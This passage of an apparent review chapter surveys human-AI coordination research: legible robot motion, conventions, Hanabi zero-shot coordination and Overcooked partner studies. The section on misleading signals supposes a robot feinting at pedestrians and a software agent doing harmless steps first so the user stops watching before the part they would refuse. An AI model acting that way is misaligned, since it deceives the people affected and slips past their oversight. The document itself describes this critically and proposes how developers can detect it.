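*Q* is higher when the action brings the arm closer to the guessed goal, and *λ* sets how much legibility matters. *L* is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's probability under the guessed goal to its probability under the most likely alternative. With the sofa example's probabilities, *L* would be log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 for the direct path and log(0.2 / 0.02) = 2.30 for the early swing.

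In a simulation with 20 people, Liu and colleagues stopped each trial halfway and asked participants which of two nearby targets the system had guessed. With ordinary assistance, people were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. With a medium setting for legibility they were right 96% of the time, and with a high setting 99%. Both settings raised average ratings of the collaboration from 4.25 out of 10 to about 7, though some people found the high setting too assertive.

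Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. When the arm moved legibly, they rated it more intuitive (8.25 out of 10, up from 5.08), and their average joystick input fell by 27%. Each reach took 12% longer, so total input per reach fell by only about 18%. People may have steered less because they could see that the robot had correctly inferred their goal, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but some may just have given in to a robot that steered strongly.

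Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A legible movement should reveal the mistake sooner, but the user may not be able to correct it. As the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its guessed goal, it reduces the weight of the user's input from 60% to as little as 20%. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. Someone used to machines that stop when released would let go to stop the arm, but the robot would misread that signal and carry on towards the wrong box, even if its own movement was perfectly legible to the user.

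### Movement compared with words, sounds and lights

A robot can also announce what it is about to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short online videos of a four-legged robot in everyday situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing. Participants chose what it would do next from six options, including turning left, stopping and "other". Their accuracy depended heavily on how the robot communicated:

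| What the robot used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 14% |
| Body movements | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken words | 82% |
| Written words | 88% |

Body movements helped a great deal, but words helped much more. People were slightly less confident with body movements than with no signal (about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 4.7), even though they were right three times as often. Combining channels did not make people more accurate than words alone.

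The comparison is probably biased towards words, because the videos showed the robot's display enlarged and the text often named the answer, as in "TURNING LEFT". Words would do worse on a noisy street or for someone who cannot read English. People watching a video also don't have to get out of the robot's way.

The study provides less evidence about signalling in the strict sense, because the robot's path stayed the same within each situation. Its body movements included bowing and sitting down, which are closer to gestures because they do not help the robot get anywhere. The hallway robots did change their paths. A robot could combine the two methods by moving early to one side and displaying text for anyone who looks up.

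### Signals from an agent with no body

By definition, signalling requires a useful action, a change in how the agent performs it, and a partner who can perceive the change. A software agent can meet all three conditions, none of which requires a body.

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename 200 holiday photos by date. The agent plans to write the day before the month, but the user may come from a country where people write the month first. The name of a photo taken on 3 April would begin with "03-04", which fits both rules, while the name of one taken on 25 April would begin with "25-04", which fits only the agent's rule. The agent can make its rule legible by renaming the 25 April photo first and pausing briefly. It has to rename that photo anyway, so the signal takes almost no extra effort.

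The same distinctions apply here as in the stairs example. If the agent starts with the photo from 25 April only because it comes first in the folder, the user gets a useful cue, but the agent has not signalled. If it writes "I'll put the day first", it has sent a message.

The message will often be the better choice. Two people on a staircase signal partly because it is faster than talking, but an agent renaming photos is seldom in such a hurry. Signalling would let the user see what the agent is doing in time to object, and words can usually do the same, provided the user understands them as intended. Where the words are ambiguous, an example can help. "By date" could mean the date the user took the photo or the date they uploaded it, and renaming a well-chosen photo first can show which.

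Either way, the signal works only if someone is watching. If the user is asleep, they learn nothing from the agent's careful choice of first photo, and the agent may have renamed all 200 by morning. An agent working alone should send its message and wait for an answer before doing anything that would be hard to undo.

### Signals that mislead

Athletes use the same abilities to deceive. A football player may lean left before kicking right, so that the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. Vesper and Sevdalis report that experts in handball, rugby and basketball are better than others at detecting such feints. Disguising a penalty kick can also make the player miss the goal.

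A feint maximises P(wrong goal | movement). A robot that can plan legible movements can therefore also plan deceptive ones if someone replaces its real goal in the formula with a false one. A delivery robot could save a few seconds by pretending to swerve towards pedestrians so that they step aside, but this would frighten them and might make them step into the path of something else.

People may not notice when a robot's signals disagree. In some of Cohen and colleagues' videos, the text announced a right turn while the robot leaned left. These conflicts did not make people less confident than they were with no signal. But the viewers had nothing at stake and might be more careful on a real pavement.

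Software can mislead in similar ways. If a progress bar moves steadily while the program is stuck, the user may think work is continuing and wait instead of stepping in. An agent could also do the harmless parts of a task first, so that the user stops watching before it reaches the part they would have refused.

A deceptive signal differs from a mistaken one or a change of plan. The adaptive hallway robot may signal left, see the person move to that side, and then signal right. It has not deceived anyone if it meant to go left when it first signalled. Developers can check for deception by recording the agent's goal at the time of each signal and comparing it with the goal that the signal suggested to people.

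Deception also makes a robot's signals less informative. If a robot is as likely to swing left before a right turn as before a left turn, observers can't use the swing to predict which way it will turn. Pedestrians who have learned this will ignore the robot's signals even when they are accurate.

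## Conventions, and what happens when they differ

An honest signal can also mislead. If an agent names a photo "03-04" for 3 April, a user who writes the month first will read it as 4 March. Either order works if everyone expects the same one. Writing the day first is a convention, like driving on the right or shaking hands.

The standard definition comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if:

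1. People in the group follow it.
2. They expect each other to follow it.
3. Each of them prefers to follow it as long as the others do, because they need to coordinate.
4. A different regularity would have solved the same problem if everyone had expected that one.

Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Sweden changed one of its conventions on 3 September 1967, when drivers throughout the country switched from the left side of the road to the right. Traffic can flow on either side, but no driver could safely have switched alone.

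Habits, moral norms and one-off signals can look like conventions:

| | Greeting | Passing side | File names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Shaking hands where everyone does | Keeping right because others do | Starting with the year because the team does |
| Habit | Always saying "hello there" | Keeping right in an empty corridor | Using lower case in a private folder |
| Moral norm | Not insulting the other person | Not shoving anyone aside | Not hiding a file under a false name |
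| One-off signal | Showing a bandaged hand instead of shaking | Stepping aside early to show the way | Adding "READ FIRST" to one file |

To tell a convention from a habit or a moral norm, it helps to ask what people would do if they expected others to behave differently. Someone who keeps right by convention would switch in a building where everyone keeps left, while someone who does it out of habit would probably stay on the right. A moral norm still applies when other people break it. A one-off signal differs from a convention because it doesn't depend on an earlier pattern of behavior, since the partner can work out its meaning from the situation.

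These categories can overlap. Refusing a handshake can insult someone, so a convention can acquire moral weight. A convention also doesn't have to be completely arbitrary. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues point out in *From partners to populations* (2021) that some solutions are more likely to catch on than others. For example, file names that start with the year sort into date order. But a team that always starts with the day will still find its files more easily than a team whose members all use different rules.

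### From one partner to a community

Psychologists study how conventions form by having one person repeatedly describe unfamiliar shapes to another. In experiments that Hawkins and colleagues review, a speaker might begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". People who missed the earlier descriptions often can't understand the short ones.

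These shortcuts belong to the pair at first. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. In 2010, Fay and colleagues had people in groups of eight play a drawing game with each other member in turn. They started afresh with the first few partners, but with later partners their initial drawings looked more and more like the ones they had already settled on. The experiment had only four groups, so it gives at best a rough idea of how quickly this happens.

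Hawkins and colleagues explain both results with a hierarchical model, in which a person has beliefs at two levels. Θ represents what words mean in the community and how much this varies, and *φ*<sub>*k*</sub> represents what they mean to a particular partner, *k*. After observing what that partner says and does, *D*<sub>*k*</sub>, the person updates both:

P(*φ*<sub>*k*</sub>, Θ | *D*<sub>*k*</sub>) ∝ P(*D*<sub>*k*</sub> | *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>) × P(*φ*<sub>*k*</sub> | Θ) × P(Θ).

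The last two terms represent the starting expectation that a new partner will probably talk like the rest of the community. The first term measures how well a possible set of meanings explains this partner's behaviour. A person can therefore learn one partner's meanings quickly while changing their beliefs about the community slowly.

Suppose an assistant starts work at a company without knowing what share of employees put the year first in file names, and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After it has seen the files of *n* employees, *k* of whom put the year first, the probability that the next employee will do so is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This probability starts at 50%, rises to 67% after one year-first employee, and reaches 86% after five. If the sixth puts the day first, it falls to 75%. The assistant can still be almost certain which order each of those six people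 uses, because it has seen their files.

The model also explains why descriptions get shorter. Suppose a speaker thinks each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the right object to the listener. Using one word has a 45% chance of misleading the listener. Using both misleads the listener only if both words mean the wrong object, which happens about 20% of the time. If the two words conflict, the listener has to guess, but this is better than being confidently wrong. As the listener keeps choosing correctly, the speaker becomes more confident in each word and can drop one.

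Speakers seem to need evidence that the listener has understood before they shorten their descriptions. They shorten them even when the listener is not allowed to speak, but not when the listener keeps making mistakes. These findings count against the rival explanation that people simply repeat words they have just heard.

A mistake can also leave the partners with conflicting evidence. If the listener picks the wrong object, the speaker learns what the word meant to the listener, while the listener learns what the speaker meant by it. Each may then adopt the other's meaning, and they will misunderstand each other again.

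### Inferring a stranger's convention

When an agent meets a stranger, it can start with what most people do and adjust for any evidence about this person. Suppose that 70% of the people in a building keep right and 30% keep left. A robot that always keeps right will clash with 30% of them. Now suppose it has a cue to the person's convention, such as a first step to one side, that is correct 90% of the time. If the cue points left, the probability that the person keeps left is

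(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

The robot should go left. If it always follows this cue, it will clash only when the cue is wrong, which is 10% of the time.

If the cue is correct only 60% of the time, the probability that the person will keep left is 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. The person will probably keep right, so the robot should ignore the cue. Following it would increase clashes from 30% to 40%. If all clashes are equally bad, a cue in this building is worth following only when it is correct more than 70% of the time.

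The best choice changes if one kind of clash is much worse. Suppose there is an open staircase on the robot's right, so that a clash on that side costs five times as much as one on the left. If an ordinary clash costs 1, the average costs per encounter are:

| What the robot does | Clashes | Cost if all clashes are equal | Cost beside the staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps right | 30% | 0.30 | 1.50 |
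| Always keeps left | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Follows the 60% cue | 40% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Follows the 90% cue | 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Without a good cue, the robot should now keep left, even though it will clash with most people.

The robot may also be able to stop and let the person walk around it. Suppose there is no staircase and stopping is a quarter as bad as a clash. The weak cue then becomes useful. If it points right, keeping right carries a 22% risk of a clash, so the robot should go ahead. If it points left, the risk is 39%, so the robot should stop.

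### Secret conventions in Hanabi

Researchers often study conventions using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. Players build a stack of each colour in ascending order and can score up to 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The game ends if players play three cards that don't fit the stacks. Players can adopt the convention that a colour hint tells the partner to play a card, although the hint literally identifies only which cards are that colour.

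In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the same problem in a stronger type of agent. It averaged 23.97 points with its training partner and 2.52 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card".

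Hu and colleagues developed other-play to remove conventions of this kind. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together will settle on one of the nine, but agents trained separately will usually settle on different ones. If the levers have no labels, two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They should both pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can single out.

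Self-play looks for the pair of strategies, *π*<sup>1</sup> and *π*<sup>2</sup>, with the highest expected score, *J*(*π*<sup>1</sup>, *π*<sup>2</sup>). Other-play instead maximises the average of *J*(*π*<sup>1</sup>, *φ*(*π*<sup>2</sup>)), where *φ* randomly relabels things that are interchangeable under the rules. In Hanabi, this means shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

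Other-play raised the agents' average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. It raised the average for an improved version of the agents from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty people from a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

However, other-play removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One agent still learned to use a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that other-play can also fail to choose consistently between equally good but incompatible strategies. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they object that zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. People also use labels that other-play ignores, as when two friends faced with numbered levers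 might both pull number 1.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and a partly different team developed in 2021, starts by removing hidden meanings from actions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) explain in *The Convention Gap* that a level-1 agent learns to interpret past actions as if its partner had chosen them at random. From a hint about red cards, for instance, it learns which cards are red but almost nothing about what to do with them. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, and each higher level builds on the one below. Because every training run starts from literal meanings, agents from separate runs can develop compatible conventions.

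### When score and preference come apart

People may dislike a partner they score well with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions. Scores did not differ reliably, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. Experienced players rated the other-play agent especially badly. One person scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet strongly preferred SmartBot. Another complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

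Siu and colleagues compare these reactions with what people said about OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Human players did not immediately understand its style, even though it was successful.

People don't necessarily dislike learned partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 241 people and eight agents, found that off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. Other-play again did badly. The correlation between game score and teamwork rating was only 0.20, excluding an agent that played at random.

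Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. Of the agent's plays that people marked as questionable, 43% were cards that the agent should have known would fail. Breaking a person's convention may look like the same kind of mistake. Someone who uses a hint to mean "play this" will think that a partner who discards the card has blundered, even if the partner took the hint literally.

### What people read into a hint

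Scores can show that players depend on conventions, but not which ones. Fukushima and colleagues therefore calculated how often cards should fail if players used only the literal content of the hints and the cards they could see. They subtracted the actual failure rate from this expected rate and called the difference the convention gap.

Suppose a player knows that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Given the cards in view, it could be any of eight cards, including one red 2 and two blue 4s. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, the probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If such cards fail much less often than this when played, the partner's choice of hints has probably conveyed more than their literal meaning.

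In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, used this measure to compare people with off-belief agents. The human data came from 9,017 plays in 425 public games on the website Hanab Live. The gaps below are calculated from unrounded figures:

| Players | Expected failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
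| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

People had the largest gap but were not the best players. They averaged 18.52 points, while Level 5 averaged 24.16. The human average includes games that ended in a third failure, which scored zero, but it rises only to 20.3 if players keep the points they had in those games.

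People and level 5 were almost equally good at interpreting the most common kind of hint. When they played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, their gaps were 40.9 and 40.3 points. They differed mainly when a colour hint pointed to one card and the player played another, where the human gap was 61.3 points and level 5's was 13.7. People also made such plays more often (2.6% of all plays, against 0.3%).

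In 193 of these plays, no hint had pointed to the card that the person played. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of those cards should have failed, but only 5.7% did. This fits a convention that Hanabi players call the finesse, in which a player points to one card to ask the partner to play another. The convention sets that other card's position in the hand. Level 5 may lack the finesse because its training ultimately starts from a random partner, whose hints about one card are never instructions to play another.

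The Hanab Live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions that includes the finesse, so the players did not have to invent it during the game. These results therefore describe taught play, not how people in general play. Even pairs with only one recorded game together, and at most two recorded games each, had a gap of 22.1 points. A partner who tends to hint about playable cards will also produce a gap, so it does not prove that partners share a convention.

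Fukushima and Puphal then tested how much level 5 depended on its apparent conventions. They blocked it from playing cards in the eight kinds of situation that contributed most to its gap, so it had to choose its next-best action. The losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77 points, while the agent lost 1.84 points when all eight were blocked together. The agent could often get around a single block. When it could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, for example, it often played the card a turn later. Removing only one convention may therefore make a pair seem less dependent on conventions than it is. The agents did not retrain, and might have recovered some of the loss if they had.

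An agent can also read too much into a partner's hints. When level 5 played with level 1, it still treated colour hints as a reason to play the card. Its plays immediately after such hints failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when it played with a copy of itself. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents scored together.

### Three policies for an agent

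An agent could try to avoid conventions, for example by writing "3 April" instead of "03-04" or pulling the lever with the 0.9 reward. This is safest when a literal message is clear and takes little effort, and the partner knows to take it literally. But people may look for intentions in an agent's actions anyway. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents, chosen at random for each game. One agent, Full, chose hints by reasoning about intent, and another, Outer, did not. Going by the literal meaning of the hints, people took similar risks with both, but their cards failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 34.4% with Outer.

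People seem to have treated Outer's hints as suggestions, even though they were not meant that way. The comparison doesn't isolate conventions, because Full also hinted about playable cards more often. Still, it suggests that to avoid misunderstandings, an agent has to make clear that it is being literal, as well as be literal.

Following the majority is safest when one convention clearly dominates and the agent has no time to learn about its partner. A driver entering Sweden should keep right without waiting to see what the first oncoming car does. But the most common convention in an agent's training data may be uncommon in the office where it works. Following the majority also puts the whole burden on people who follow the minority convention. In the corridor example, a robot that always keeps right clashes only with people who keep left.

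Inferring the partner's convention is safest when the agent has a reliable cue and can observe the partner before committing. It is especially useful if they will meet again. The danger is that both adapt at once, as when two people block each other in a corridor. Vesper and colleagues describe a greeting that fails because an East Asian person bows while a European offers a hand. Either could adopt the other's custom, but if both do, the greeting fails again. They could also create a "third-culture" greeting, as the people describing shapes created their own names for them.

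An assistant can avoid this problem by adapting to its user and then keeping the same rule until the user asks for a change. It can also switch policies as it learns more and as the stakes change. On its first day at a company, it might name a file the way most employees do, then follow the user's own rule after seeing their folder. In a contract, where misreading a date could be expensive, it should write out the month.

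## Tests with unfamiliar human partners in cooperative games

An assistant that adapts to its users still has to cope with people who behave unlike anyone it encountered in training. The usual test is Overcooked, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a simplified version of a commercial video game.

A person and an AI agent each control a cook in a small shared kitchen, the person using the arrow keys. The cooks carry three onions to a pot, one at a time, and the soup then takes 20 time steps to cook. One of them fetches a dish, fills it and takes it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns the pair 20 points, and they try to serve as many as they can in 400 time steps. The cooks can't stand on the same square, so one who stops in a narrow passage blocks the other.

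Suppose one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person goes to get a dish instead. An agent that assumes its partner always makes the best move will expect the person to turn back for the onion, so it will also go to get a dish, and neither will fill the second pot.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, each of which makes coordination difficult in a different way:

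| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tiny space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks walk round a narrow loop and get in each other's way if they choose opposite directions |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | The cooks do better if they pass onions over a counter, which is not obvious |

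Overcooked suits these experiments because computers can simulate it very quickly, and people can learn the rules in a few minutes and play in a web browser. Its code is also public. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination.

### From self-play to a varied population

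Self-play had already produced agents that could beat experts at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why it works less well for cooperation. In the competitive example, an agent assumes that its opponent will play well and chooses a move that should earn 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent assumes that its partner will play well and aims for 8 points. If the partner makes a mistake, the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

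To prepare an agent for real people, Carroll and colleagues first trained a neural network on recordings to choose the actions that people chose in similar situations, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained the agent with this clone as its partner. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher overall than agents trained by self-play or in a population that learned together. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

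Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that an agent could do even better without any human recordings. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play so that each could develop its own conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners ranging from beginners to experts. These partners stayed fixed while a new agent trained with all of them, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

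The new agent did much better when it had trained with unskilled partners as well as experts. With a model trained to imitate human play, its team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per round, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with experts. With a partner that had not learned to play, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. In a test with 114 people, the agent trained with the full range of partners delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated humans. People also preferred it to all of these.

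### What each kind of test can hide

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is easy to run and good at exposing arbitrary conventions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which four agents must each reach a different one of four destinations. They can divide the destinations in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with agents from other runs. Separately trained agents failed together in a similar way in Hanabi.

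But agents can do well in cross-play because they share habits that people lack. Strouse and colleagues found that people moved much less often than the partners most agents had trained with. If all the agents in a cross-play test keep moving, the test cannot measure how well any of them would cope with a person who stops to think.

Testing an agent with clones, models trained to imitate human players, is closer to real play, but the clones don't learn during a round. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They used half to train the agent's practice partner and the other half to train the clone for testing. These two clones probably resemble each other more than either resembles a stranger, because their training data was so similar. The clones also sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action whenever this happened.

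Compared with the agent that had trained with a clone, the self-play agents did worse with clones than with real people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to get good results from the self-play agents, which the clones could not do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) mentions this kind of adaptation as a reason for testing its agents with 25 people.

A newer kind of stand-in for a human partner is a language model that acts out a personality. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) told a model to play as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic cook. The neurotic cook, for example, hesitated before taking the initiative. This makes the partners more varied, but nobody can tell from the game alone whether neurotic people play that way.

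Tests with real people avoid these problems, but a team's score does not show how the partners achieved it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) points out that people may compensate for an agent that is idle or doesn't adapt, so a team can score highly even when the agent cooperates little. People may also care about differences that don't affect the score. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people preferred the agent trained on a human clone to the agent from the population that learned together, though they delivered about as many soups with each.

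### Varying partners and kitchens together

Most of these agents train and play in the same kitchen. Zhang and colleagues wanted an agent that could handle a new partner and a new kitchen at once, so they developed a two-stage training method. In the first stage, several partner agents learn by self-play across many automatically generated kitchens, and the researchers save a copy of each partner early, midway and late in training. In the second, a new agent learns to cooperate with these fixed copies, again across many kitchens.

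The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next. In simplified form, its training maximises

*J* = E[*S*(*π*, *π*<sub>*p*</sub>; *m*)] − *λL*.

*S* is the score that agent *π* earns with partner *π*<sub>*p*</sub> in kitchen *m*, and E means the average over partners and kitchens. *L* is the penalty for poor predictions, and *λ* sets how much it matters. The penalty is the average of

−log P(next state | *z*, *a*),

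where *z* is the agent's internal summary of the round so far and *a* is its own next action. If the agent gave a probability of 0.8 to what then happened, the penalty for that step is 0.22. If it gave a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The next state includes the partner's position and whatever the partner has just picked up or put down, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner.

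Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with 73 people, each of whom played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step round with the agent and one with each of five rivals, in random order. The new agent's teams had the highest average score, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained in the kitchen where they played. People also rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

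Removing the prediction term clearly lowered scores in cross-play between agents. No human participants played with that version, so the study doesn't show how much prediction helped people. The closest competing agent in the human test had also trained across many kitchens, but by self-play rather than with varied partners, and without the prediction term. Either difference could explain its lower score.

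### Can a partner model replace co-representation?

The agent learned to predict, more accurately than chance, whether its human partners would stand still or move in a particular direction. Its predictions were better for people who scored higher, perhaps because skilled players move more consistently.

The agent's internal summary also reflected how skilled its partner was. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from this summary whether an artificial partner came from early, midway or late in training. When they applied the classifier to rounds with people, its predictions loosely matched the people's reported experience with Overcooked.

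The agent acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, it held an onion near a pot that contained one onion, while a pot farther away contained two. With a skilled artificial partner, it usually put its onion in the nearer pot. With a beginner, it was more likely to walk to the farther pot and complete a soup itself. Zhang and colleagues think it expected the skilled partner to bring the next onion.

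The agent uses an estimate of its partner to choose its own action, which is part of what co-representation may do for people. But Zhang and colleagues say that the estimate captures broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do. An expert who always walks round Coordination Ring the other way could look like a beginner, and the agent might then take over jobs that the expert was about to do.

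The agent uses the same summary to predict the next state and to choose its action, so it may also be prone to the interference that comes with co-representation. This problem is hard to detect in Overcooked because what the partner does is nearly always relevant to the agent's choice.

Another 2026 result suggests that prediction matters less than training with varied partners. Kang and colleagues' agent also learns to predict its partner's actions. Removing this prediction lowered its average cross-play score in Counter Circuit from 168.0 to 141.7, while removing its most unusual training partners instead lowered the score to 38.3. This comparison again involved only agents.

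### Partners that avoid places, and agents that steer

In Kang and colleagues' method, called state blocking, the partners lose points during training for getting close to certain states of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular passage. They are still rewarded for serving soup, so they learn to do it another way. By changing which states carry a penalty, the researchers can produce partners with many different habits without redesigning the kitchen.

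A partner that had to avoid the onions could do very little, so the method gradually stops penalising states that are essential to the task. The main agent has no such penalties, and it practises half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

Forty people played 60-second rounds with this agent and several others. It had the highest average score in each of the five kitchens. Averaged across the kitchens, it also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for how smoothly the partners worked together. However, collisions per delivery can fall just because the team delivers more soup, even if the number of collisions stays the same. The measure also doesn't show which partner got out of the way.

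Sheng and Paleja instead train an agent to influence its team. They first train several teams of agents, with a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful soon. A second network learns to recognise which of these teams a stretch of play resembles. The final agent earns a bonus whenever play becomes more like that of a high-scoring team.

Suppose there are only two reference teams, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If play is 30% like the better team and 70% like the worse one, its estimated quality is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the percentages are reversed ten steps later, the estimate rises to 0.75, and the agent earns a bonus based on the difference of 0.20.

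Ten people played alone with this agent and with two rival agents, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Sheng and Paleja report statistically significant gains in four of their 12 planned comparisons. In a kitchen that required a long chain of steps, one person and the agent averaged 251.4, compared with 217.0 and 173.7 with the rival agents. In a three-cook version of Forced Coordination, two people and the agent scored 479.1, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 with the rival agents.

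To work with unfamiliar people, Kang and colleagues prepare their agent for habits it would not have chosen, while Sheng and Paleja train theirs to move the team towards habits that have worked before. Sheng and Paleja's reference teams consist entirely of agents, so their agent may steer people towards machine conventions. They warn that such systems could encourage efficient patterns that some people don't want, or disrupt coordination between the people in a team. In the three-cook games, people trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

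### Who adapts to whom

In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the task. When a person came from the other direction, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In Cramped Room, these agents always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The agent trained with a human clone was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a dish to the pot, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

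A stubborn agent can therefore score well if its partners are accommodating, just as someone who never steps aside in a corridor can get through if other people usually do. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, give an example from Cramped Room, where 23 people each played 20 rounds with the same self-play agent. The number of soups did not change reliably over the session, but people delivered a growing share of them. The agent did not learn between rounds, so the change must have begun with the people.

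McDonald and Gonzalez think people were probably learning, but that this barely affected the scores because the agent could do most of the work by itself. By contrast, 18 human pairs improved steadily as they developed a way of working together. The study was mainly a demonstration of new software, and it counted only deliveries. A person who delivers more soups may be carrying fewer onions, so a higher count doesn't show that people did more work overall.

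Strouse and colleagues looked for signs that their agent was adapting to its human partners. It moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that people blocked its way less often. It also used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. This shows that the agent was flexible, but not that it responded to its particular partner, because an agent that chose a pot at random would also use both equally.

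Ratings have a similar weakness, because people who have just served a lot of soup may give their partner credit for adapting when they did most of the adapting themselves. The herding study took a more direct approach by comparing people's choices with those of human pairs. An Overcooked study could first record how each person plays with another human, then measure how much their play changes with an agent. To test whether the agent adapts, an experimenter could play with it while always circling clockwise, then while always circling anticlockwise, and see whether the agent changes direction.

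It isn't always bad for people to adapt. In the jumping study, pairs coordinated well because only one partner adjusted. But having to change a lifelong habit burdens a person in a way the score doesn't measure.

### From game scores to safe assistance

It is tempting to conclude that an agent that scores well with strangers would make a safe assistant. But these studies measure very little of what makes coordination safe:

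| Requirement for safe coordination | What the Overcooked studies measure |
|---|---|
| The partners do not physically collide | Collisions, though these cost only a little time |
| The agent does not act on a misread go-ahead | Nothing, because the agent never needs permission |
| The person does not rely on the agent too much | Sometimes trust, but not whether the agent deserves it |
| The person can correct or stop the agent | Nothing, because the person can only get in its way |

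The games are also very short. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used longer, four-minute games, partly because games of the usual length gave agents too little time to adapt. Even four minutes is too short to show whether people will gradually stop checking an agent that has been right 50 times in a row. Short games may therefore make an agent that learns slowly look less capable than it is, and one that makes rare mistakes look safer than it is.

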